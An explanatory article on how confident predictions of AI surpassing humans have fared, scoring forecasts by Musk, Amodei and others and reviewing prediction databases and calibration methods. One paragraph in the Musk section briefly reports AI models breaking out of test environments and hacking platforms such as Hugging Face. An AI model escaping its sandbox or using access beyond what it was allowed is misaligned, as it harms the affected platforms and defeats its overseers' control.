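# How confident predictions that AI would soon surpass humans have turned out

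## What counts as a short-horizon claim, and how can one be scored?

Since the 2010s, heads of AI companies, researchers and users of internet forums have named dates by which artificial intelligence (AI) would match or surpass people, often only months or a few years ahead. Here, a short-horizon claim is a public statement that AI will reach some human or superhuman level within about five years. Its lead time is the time between the statement and its deadline. Most of these claims concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people can do, or superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. Neither term has an agreed test. Many of the deadlines have now passed, so we can check how often the claims came true, though the answer depends a good deal on how we grade them.

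Elon Musk, who then ran Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, made a well-known claim of this kind in April 2024. In an interview livestreamed on his social network X, he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that his guess was that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", about 21 months away. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, noted that Musk had previously expected full AGI only in 2029. In January 2026, after the deadline had passed, Musk said in Davos that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of that year and would come "no later than next year", according to the transcript published by the World Economic Forum. His new forecast suggests he did not think AI had met the earlier deadline.

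### What a scorer needs

Scoring a claim requires a date, a definition, a stated confidence and a way to check the result. Musk's guess had a usable date but mostly lacked the other three.

How Musk's prediction scores depends on what "smarter than any one human" means. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, publicly challenged Musk to a bet, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the stake from $1 million to $10 million. A few days later, in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus explained that he took the claim to mean that by the end of 2025 AI would do any intellectual work that any human can do. On that reading, a single counterexample would refute the claim. On a looser reading, an AI only has to outperform each individual person overall, even if it fails at things most people find easy.

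Marcus listed tasks that he doubted AI would manage in time, and he and Musk would have had a lot to negotiate about them. Seven of his eleven everyday tasks need a body or a vehicle, such as cleaning an unfamiliar house or riding a mountain bike through a forest. A claim about being smart may not cover those. Others, like writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, need people to judge the result. Musk never answered the offer, so the two never agreed on terms.

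Graders have nonetheless reached much the same verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the claim as missed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, also lists as missed a slightly earlier version that Musk posted in March 2024. It applies the strict reading, on the grounds that no AI had surpassed any single human "across the full range of cognitive tasks". Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, was more guarded: "Mostly false, though jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult." "Jagged" means that AI is very good at some tasks and poor at neighbouring ones, so a system can pass the loose test while failing the strict one.

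### Why an olympiad medal is easier to settle than AGI

In February 2022 two researchers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave probabilities for a narrower claim, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. They required the AI to exist before the contest and work within its time limits.

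In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's system had solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limits, scoring 35 out of 42 points. The olympiad's coordinators marked the solutions by the criteria they use for students, and Christiano conceded.

Even this clear case needed detailed terms. Christiano set them out on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He ruled out partial credit, said what would happen if a proof were too long for any human contestant to produce, and barred a company from entering a hundred systems and reporting whichever one won. The deadline was still ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had written of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano was estimating the probability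 that an AI built before the July contest would succeed at it. Christiano would have raised his probability to about 10% if AIs could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

AGI forecasts are hard to score from the start, because people who use the word are often predicting different events. In Taylor's collection, one forecaster, Victor Taelin, defines AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as well as he does, while another, David Patterson, defines it as AI that can do all jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a more measurable definition, AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception, tested with adapted versions of human psychological tests. By this measure, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored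 57%.

A percentage score for progress toward AGI is still open to dispute over the definition behind it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of AGI definitions and finds that the one used here is well grounded in a century of test construction, but leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, uses a different taxonomy of human abilities and treats the remaining distance as something nobody yet knows how to measure well.

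Meanwhile, Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had already been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). He said much the same in September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. So a prediction of "AGI by 2025" could be plainly wrong judged by the 57% score, but only a few months early judged by Huang's account.

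Forecasts about benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks that researchers use to score AI models) can also be ambiguous. The AGI Society cites Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal. The model scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its own reasoning between requests. Even a forecast as specific as "90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" could therefore be true or false depending on the test software, which few forecasters would have thought to specify.

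A claim precise enough for everybody to agree on the outcome may still reveal rather little about how close AI is to surpassing humans. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medal was only incremental progress, because AI systems could already solve easy and medium olympiad problems, and the one hard problem of 2025 was so hard that failing it ruled out little. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, which by his rule is usually the sixth, below 4%. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that Google's system and OpenAI's, which got the same score, both failed the sixth problem. Vague claims are less risky for the person who makes them, and *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI* complains that this rewards vagueness and punishes people who risk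 being wrong.

### Five verdicts

Deciding after a deadline whether a prediction came true is called resolution, and five verdicts cover the possible results.

- **Met:** the thing happened by the deadline.
- **Partly met:** the claim is true on one reasonable reading and false on another.
- **Met late:** the thing happened, but after the deadline.
- **Missed:** the deadline has passed and the thing has not happened.
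- **Not yet due:** the deadline is still ahead.

The prediction of an olympiad gold was met. If an AI had first solved the 2025 problems that autumn, a fair score would have been "partly met", because the result would have satisfied Yudkowsky's end-of-year wording but not Christiano's condition.

The label "met late" is for predictions that came true after their deadline, because calling them "wrong" would leave out that they came true. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists this as falsified and notes that a computer took the title in 1997. The prediction came true, but 29 years late, and someone deciding how much to trust the next such claim should know both facts.

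Musk's guess about 2025 was wrong, but another claim from the interview is not yet due. Morris reported Musk as saying that AI would be smarter than every human on earth within five years. In the fuller quotation that Marcus printed, Musk said that the "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed all humans in that time. Marcus wrote that he did not really understand this. Whoever scores the claim in 2029 will have to choose between Musk's quoted words and the newspaper's simpler version.

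### Scoring confidence

A verdict doesn't reflect how sure the speaker was. If a prediction fails, someone who thought it 55% likely gets the same mark as someone who was certain, which seems unfair. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches how often a forecaster is right. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950 to judge weather forecasts, according to Calibration Ledger's *Methodology*. A forecast with probability *p* scores (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all her forecasts. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

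Suppose five claims reach their deadlines and one proves true. A forecaster who said 90% each time scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on the true claim and 0.9² = 0.81 on each of the other four, for a total of 3.25 and an average of 0.65. A forecaster who said 20% each time scores 0.64 on the true claim and 0.04 on each of the others, for a total of 0.80 and an average of 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster did better even though she had no idea which claim would come true, because she was right about how often such claims do. The first forecaster did much worse than someone who said 50% each time, who would average 0.25.

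Organisers of forecasting tournaments rank entrants with scores of this kind, and those who are accurate over many questions are known as superforecasters. A score on one question is very little evidence of skill. On the olympiad gold, Christiano's 8% scores 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16% scores 0.71, both very poor, because both men thought the gold unlikely and it happened. Christiano had suggested in advance that a win for Yudkowsky should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, but added that a much smaller shift would be reasonable, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

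Most short-horizon claims cannot get a Brier score because the speaker gives no probability. Musk's missed prediction would get a penalty of 0.36 if his "probably" meant 60%, and 0.81 if it meant 90%. If the scorer fills in the number, the score partly reflects the scorer's own judgment.

### The public scorekeepers

Several projects now keep running tallies of AI predictions, and their totals are not comparable, because each project collects a different sort of claim.

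AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it considers the loudest public forecasts. Its issue of September 4, 2026 listed 11, of which five had come due, with one hit and four misses. It publishes the criterion and the dated evidence for each verdict, and two AI models check the grading separately. This is more than most scorekeepers do, but the verdicts still depend heavily on the criteria. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. The Ledger grades this by whether demand for radiologists or their number fell. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That settles whether AI displaced them, but Hinton literally predicted that software would become better at reading scans, which this criterion doesn't test.

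The Ledger's single hit, the olympiad gold credited to Yudkowsky, is odder because he did not predict that the medal would come. He put the chance at somewhere over 16%, and won his argument with Christiano because he thought gold was less unlikely than Christiano did. The Ledger scores claims only as hits or misses, which doesn't suit a forecast like that. Without that entry, none of its four remaining confident claims came true, though four is a very small sample and the claims were chosen for how loudly they were made.

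The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions goes back to the 1950s and is useful for exact wording. It lists only falsified and open claims, not those that came true, so nobody can work out a success rate from it. A forecaster with three entries might have made three predictions or three hundred. The Archive also supplies deadlines that speakers left out. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes under a second of thought, "either now or in the near future". The Archive closed that entry as of 2021, though Ng gave no year.

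Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) is also a list of misses, with 44 statements by 30 people up to late August 2026. Its compilers are more open about the weak entries, including Ng's. They count every statement separately, so Musk accounts for six of the 44. A list like this grows each time someone restates a failed prediction with a new date.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, comes closest to giving a real success rate because it publishes a fixed batch of forecasts every year and grades all of them the next. Of 69 graded forecasts since 2018, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% counting each partial hit as half. The ten forecasts made in 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

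The forecasters grade themselves but give reasons that readers can check. Some grades look generous. A 2021 forecast said that small models would match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The best score was 90.88%, from a model with 2.44 billion parameters. The forecasters counted a hit because a model with 475 million parameters, about a fifth as many, scored 89.53%. Under their own rule, coming close to a threshold without crossing it earns only a partial. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) explains that a forecast about opposition to data centers swaying the 2026 elections got a partial because the November results were still unknown at publication. On the five-verdict scale, that forecast was not yet due.

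The larger limitation is that most of the 69 forecasts concern company deals, regulation, chips or particular research results within twelve months, and very few say that AI will equal people at anything. A hit rate near one half is therefore weak evidence about claims of AGI. One of the nine open forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is about AGI and reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The authors have not defined AGI, and if they do so only when they grade the forecast, their choice of definition will decide the result.

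## What did earlier studies of AI predictions find?

People were predicting dates for human-level AI long before the 2010s. Herbert Simon, whose chess prediction came true 29 years late, also wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Other writers often cite the line from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. The prediction was wrong with either date. Muehlhauser notes that the surrounding passage is about which jobs are worth automating, and that Simon expected people to keep an economic edge in work such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. Simon therefore expected machines to replace fewer workers than the quotation suggests, but he still wrote that they would be technically capable of doing any human job.

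Marvin Minsky may not have made a famous prediction attributed to him. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine feature about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied it when the article appeared and later said the quotation was made up. Muehlhauser gives reasons to believe him. The article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, misspells the robot's name and says the robot could explore the moon for months, though a later historian wrote that it could barely navigate a straight corridor. Still, Minsky was certainly an optimist, and he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

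The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he guessed that a machine far cleverer than any person would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his first date.

Other researchers of the time were less hopeful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines getting smarter than people was "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications give no date, and suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. Collections of old predictions may therefore overrepresent researchers who expected fast progress.

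### The first database

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) was the first systematic study of AI predictions. It used a collection that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions, including arguments that AI is impossible and scenarios without dates. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with mental abilities comparable to a person's.

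Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance. He counted a survey of many experts as one prediction, at the date of the median expert. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for some partial kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. Many entries required judgment. For example, "within thirty years" could be a range, which would put AI 15 years away, or a deadline, which would put it 30 years away.

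Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts do best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and someone who forecasts AI decades ahead gets almost none. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that takes only hard work and money, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, which they can't. Many forecasters assumed that AI would arrive once computers were fast enough, without arguing that no new ideas were needed.

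Experts' predicted dates for AI were commonly fifty years apart. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reported a standard deviation of 26 years even after leaving out every date beyond 2100. The most common prediction, made in 34 of the 95 cases, was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. A popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but far enough away that nobody will prove her wrong during her career. The cluster fits other explanations too, and Armstrong and Sotala called it only weak evidence that experts prefer that range.

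They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster would die, and they compared that year with the predicted date of AI. If the law held, the differences would cluster around zero. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of zero, so they rejected the law. This test would miss a tendency to predict AI well before one's own death. A later check by the research group AI Impacts partly addresses this. If people fitted AI into their remaining years, older forecasters should predict shorter waits, but the group's *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

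### Two comparisons that went wrong

Armstrong and Sotala reported that predictions by 62 experts looked almost the same as those by 33 non-experts, and concluded that expertise added nothing. The comparison rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Its "expert authority" column marked predictions that relied on an expert's unexplained judgment rather than, say, a model or a philosophical argument. That column had 62 entries, the same as the number of supposed experts. So an expert who gave reasons counted as a non-expert, and a layman who deferred to experts counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and two others appeared in both groups.

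Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction. He argued that AI experts are still poor at predicting when AI will arrive, because they disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and the psychology of expertise gives reason to expect poor predictions. The disagreement is the strongest reason. If experts' dates for one event lie fifty years apart, many of them must be badly wrong whenever it happens. This doesn't show that experts as a group know no more than anyone else, and the data could no longer support that claim.

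Armstrong and Sotala also compared all the predictions with the 15 that had already failed. The two sets had similar lead times, so they inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same errors as earlier ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this inference doesn't work. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI, one in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By 2011, with no AI, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three from 1980, two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine. Failed predictions therefore tend to have shorter lead times even if forecasters never change their habits. If the failures have lead times similar to those of the whole collection, the later predictions must have been different from the earlier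 ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

AI Impacts also compared predictions made before and after 2000, and found that both groups put AI a similar number of years away. The later forecasters may have been ignoring the evidence of the intervening years, but the similarity could also be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has the same small chance of arriving every year should expect the same wait in 2010 as in 1990.

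### The cleaned data

AI Impacts edited the collection before analyzing it, cutting it from 95 predictions to 65. It removed surveys, duplicates, entries that were not about general AI, and some that the compilers seemed to have gathered in a biased way. If one person made several predictions within ten years, it counted them as one. It also added a few predictions that the original search missed. The median date stayed at 2030 under Armstrong's coding.

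AI Impacts then recoded the predictions, because Armstrong's method could assign dates fifty years apart to "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". Its main measure was the earliest year by which a person's statement implied that AI was more likely than not. The median was 2037. This measure tends to give later dates than people actually expect, since someone who privately expects AI in 2020 but publicly agrees that it will exist by 2060 is recorded as 2060.

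Six predictions from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be 1.6%, the same as six coin tosses all landing heads. This is some evidence for the founders' reputation for optimism, but it is based on very few people.

AI Impacts also sorted forecasters by occupation, and Armstrong, in an analysis that Grace published with her correction, did the same for lead times.

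| Forecasters | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

People working specifically on AGI expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers. They may have known more about it, but people who think AGI is near also have more reason to work on it, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The groups are small, and the medians for futurists and for others are based on six predictions each.

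People who volunteer predictions also seem to give earlier dates than people who are surveyed. AI Impacts compared seven survey results with public statements by similar kinds of people. Three of the surveys gave later median dates, by 7, 11 and 23 years, one gave a date two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts estimates the difference at roughly a decade, which is high given such mixed results. Two of the seven results come from a single series of interviews that also supplied some of the public statements. Still, earlier dates in public statements are what one would expect if people with exciting views are the most likely to publish them.

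### The 1972 survey

The only known survey of AI researchers from the field's early decades is a 1972 poll that the British AI researcher Donald Michie published the following year. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the poll covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and it is unclear whether Michie ran it himself. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that when they were asked how many years it would take computers to show adult human intelligence, nobody chose five, one chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty, and 26 chose more than fifty.

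The respondents to this poll were less optimistic than early AI researchers are commonly thought to have been. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, observed that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong, so most respondents had not expected human-level AI by 2014. The median answer, fifty years, was also longer than in nearly all the surveys taken since. Some people who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up, because the poll offered no option between twenty and fifty years.

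The fifty-year predictions reached their deadline in 2022, and no AI was at human level by then. GPT-4, released the next year, scored only 27% on the ten-part measure of AGI described earlier. Only the 26 people who said "more than fifty years", the largest group, have not been proved wrong. They picked an option with no end date, so they took much less risk than the person who said ten years.

Armstrong and Sotala's method gave a survey like Michie's the same weight as one magazine interview. Michie's survey had 63 answers, while Grace counted only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. Counting people rather than publications would have made the field of the early 1970s look much more cautious.

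### Few short-horizon claims

Almost none of this evidence concerns claims with a lead time of five years or less. Armstrong and Sotala do not say how many of their 95 predictions were that short. Any such claim made before 2007 would have come due by 2012, and only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed by then, so at most 15 of the pre-2007 predictions were that short. Most of those 15 were probably longer, because they clustered around the same 15 to 25 years as the rest. The quotation that Minsky disowned, which gave a range of three to eight years, is unusual for its time.

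The 15 failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they look. They were all about more or less the same event, so the absence of human-level AI in 2012 made them all wrong at once. Estimating how often short-horizon claims come true requires claims about many different events, including some that have happened.

The 65 cleaned predictions also come from a narrow range of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of them belong to three groups: five forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close circle of futurists who formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel did in 2011 and 2012. MIRI's contractors did the search. MIRI had also created LessWrong, the forum where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, in machine learning for example,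 would have found a fairly different set of forecasts.

Many of the predicted dates in the database have not arrived yet. Someone who gave the most common answer, 16 to 25 years, in 2011 was predicting a date between 2027 and 2036, and the median prediction of the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed was 2031. These forecasts could still prove right, although people who answered 16 to 25 years in 1970 were wrong by decades. If Jensen Huang is right that AGI is already here, the 16-to-25-year forecasts from 2011 were slightly too pessimistic.

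## What did the heads of AI companies predict, and what happened?

The collection that Armstrong and Sotala studied included few predictions with a lead time of five years or less. The heads of AI companies have since made many. Elon Musk has predicted a date for human-level AI or superintelligence at least eight times since 2020, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a date every year since 2023. Executives have also predicted that AI would write most code or take people's jobs, and Google's former head Eric Schmidt has predicted that it would rival the best mathematicians. Those narrower claims need to be scored separately, and the dates that follow are all for general ability.

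### Elon Musk

Musk's earliest prediction with a date was a warning. In 2014 he commented on the website Edge that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was within five years, "10 years at most". The comment later disappeared, but a forum post titled *Musk on AGI Timeframes* preserves the text, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reports that his spokespeople confirmed it. Although the post's title mentions AGI, Musk did not say what level of ability AI would reach, so this is not a short-horizon claim.

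The warning has held up better than his AGI forecasts. He wrote that the leading AI companies believed they could stop bad superintelligences from "escaping into the Internet". *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes AI models that broke out of their test environments and hacked platforms such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These models were not superintelligences, but anyone who finds such episodes seriously dangerous could say the warning came true about two years late.

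Musk first predicted a date for AI's abilities in July 2020, when The Independent quoted him as saying that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. He added that this would make things "unstable or weird" but need not be a disaster. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online catalogue, lists the claim as incorrect because by 2025 AI systems had beaten people on many narrow benchmarks but had not surpassed any single person across arbitrary tasks. This claim is easier to judge than his later ones, because a system that is ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others is not "vastly" smarter on any ordinary reading.

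In May 2022 Musk allowed much more time, saying that 2029 felt like "a pivotal year" and that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then, according to The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022). That was about seven years away, so the claim falls outside the five-year limit. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a bet against it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, and he had not accepted by early June.

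Musk shortened his timeline again in November 2023, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. Sato (2023) reported him saying that AI was less than three years from being able to write a novel as good as J.K. Rowling's, or to "discover new physics or invent new technology". The New York Times' summary, archived by News Sniffer, left out these examples and said he predicted AGI, "problem-solving like the human brain", in less than three years, which would be a much harder test to meet. The three years ended on November 29, 2026. Because Musk joined his examples with "or", meeting one of them is enough. Whether any AI novel is as good as Rowling's depends on who judges it, but AI systems have devised new algorithms, which are new technology on a generous reading, so the prediction was partly met.

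In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reports that he gave a similar forecast the next month, replying "Next year" when a Google product head asked how long it would be until AGI.

In 2025 Musk made the prediction that is easiest to check of all his predictions. Taylor quotes him as saying that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure", and as defining it as "smarter than any human at anything". The prediction has a date, a definition and a stated confidence, which hardly any of his others do. It is also the hardest to fulfil, because it fails if some person still beats every AI at even one task. The deadline is the end of December 2026, and the prediction seems very unlikely to come true in the month that remains. In October 2025, according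 to Sherwood News (2026), Musk gave Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, a 10% chance of becoming the first AGI. The two statements are compatible if he expected another company to build AGI first, but he didn't say so.

| Date | What Musk said would happen | Deadline | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | July 2025 | 5 years | Missed |
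| May 2022 | AGI; he would be surprised otherwise | 2029 | About 7 years | Not yet due |
| November 2023 | A Rowling-level novel, new physics or new technology | November 2026 | 3 years | Partly met |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | 21 months | Missed |
| April 2024 | AI beyond all humans | April 2029 | 5 years | Not yet due |
| May 2024 | AGI "next year" | End of 2025 | 19 months | Missed |
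| 2025 | Superintelligence, "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Under 2 years | Not yet due |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human, perhaps this year, "no later than next year" | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 1–2 years | Not yet due |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than all of humanity together | 2030 or 2031 | 5 years | Not yet due |
| July 2026 | AI beyond the sum of human intelligence | July 2031 | 5 years | Not yet due |

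### Do Musk's dates recede?

In the five and a half years between July 2020 and January 2026, Musk's deadline for AI smarter than a single person slipped by only one and a half to two and a half years, from mid-2025 to the end of 2026 or 2027. Except for the 2029 tweet, every deadline he gave for this level of AI fell between 2025 and 2027.

His deadline began to slip once the predicted period arrived, and it has since moved back roughly as fast as time has passed. In the 21 months from April 2024 to January 2026, it moved back by 12 months if measured by the date he hoped for, and by 24 months if measured by the latest date he allowed for.

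Elon Musk has repeatedly pushed back his date for AI surpassing all humans combined. In April 2024 he said it would happen within five years. In January 2026 he told one interviewer he was "confident" it would happen by 2030, as Fortune (2026) reported, and then told an audience in Davos that it would probably be "by 2030 or 2031, call it 5 years from now", according to NDTV (2026). The summary published with his July interview in The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), again puts the date about five years away. The deadline therefore moved back 27 months in the 27 months between the first and last statements. He may mean "five years" only as a round number, but one would expect a forecaster who had learned something from two years of rapid progress to shorten or lengthen that estimate.

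The clustering also makes his oldest claim look better than his newer ones when measured by the delay ratio, which is the time something took divided by the time the claim allowed. Suppose AI smarter than any human arrives at the end of 2027, the latest date Musk now gives. The 2020 claim allowed five years, and the AI would have taken seven and a half, for a ratio of 1.5. The April 2024 claim, which Musk made with four more years of evidence, allowed 21 months, and the AI would have taken almost 45, for a ratio of about 2.2.

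Musk's promises about self-driving cars show the receding deadline more clearly. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, an open letter from 2022, Marcus reminds him that he said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and that he had said much the same every year since. If so, the deadline moved back a year each year for at least seven years. Drivers could see each time that the promise had failed, whereas people can dispute whether a date for AGI has slipped. Musk did keep his promise to deliver Tesla's Cybertruck, though Morris notes that it arrived more than two years late. *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, published in The Economist in July 2026, describes Teslas driving themselves off the assembly line at his Texas factory. That is real progress, though driving out of a factory is much simpler than driving on any road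 in any weather.

### Dario Amodei and "powerful AI"

In August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast when something "kind of human level" would arrive. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He gave a timeframe for one, a model that would seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so, which he thought "could happen in two or three years".

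He added that a model at that level might not be dangerous to humanity's existence, be able to take over most AI research or seriously change how the economy works. He expected those thresholds to come at various times after that. "Human-level AI in two or three years" is a poor summary of his answer, because the estimate applied only to the lowest level he discussed.

The deadline fell between August 2025 and August 2026. Judging by how models come across in conversation, Amodei was right. But he also said the model would sound educated "across the board", and GPT-5 was still far from a well-educated adult on the ten-part measure of AGI described earlier. His prediction was partly met, and came much closer than anything Musk said about 2025.

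In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what he calls powerful AI, which he sums up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is hard to tell how soon he expected it, because he and Anthropic have described the forecast in at least four ways. In March 2025 Anthropic cited the essay on its website and wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The web page announced a formal submission to the White House, in which Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

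The web page and the submission make different forecasts. The web page gives a date by which powerful AI will exist, so a scorer can mark the forecast as missed if there is no powerful AI by the spring of 2027. The submission gives the earliest plausible date, so "could emerge as soon as" would not be false even if powerful AI came in 2035. The submission's "2027" also allows most of a year more than the web page's "early 2027". People usually quote the web page, as Taylor does.

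Amodei's recollections of his earlier prediction also differ. In the January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) says that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be "considerably further out", and that he had written the same in 2024. A few weeks later, when Patel interviewed him again for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he remembered having said "2026, maybe 2027". He called it a hunch and said he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two.

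| Date | What Amodei or Anthropic said would happen | Deadline | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI like a well-educated person in an hour's talk | August 2025 to August 2026 | 2–3 years | Partly met |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI in 2026, maybe 2027 (as he recalled it in 2026) | End of 2027 | About 3 years | Not yet due |
| January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks, "quite likely" | Early 2027 to early 2028 | 2–3 years | Not yet due |
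| March 2025 | Powerful AI "will emerge" (Anthropic's web page) | Early 2027 | 2 years | Not yet due |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI in perhaps 1–2 years, perhaps much later | None | None | Cannot be scored |
| Early 2026 | Powerful AI: about 50% within one to three years, at least 90% within ten | Early 2029 and early 2036 | 3 and 10 years | Not yet due |
| June 2026 | Powerful AI likely if scaling continues "only a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | 1–2 years | Not yet due |

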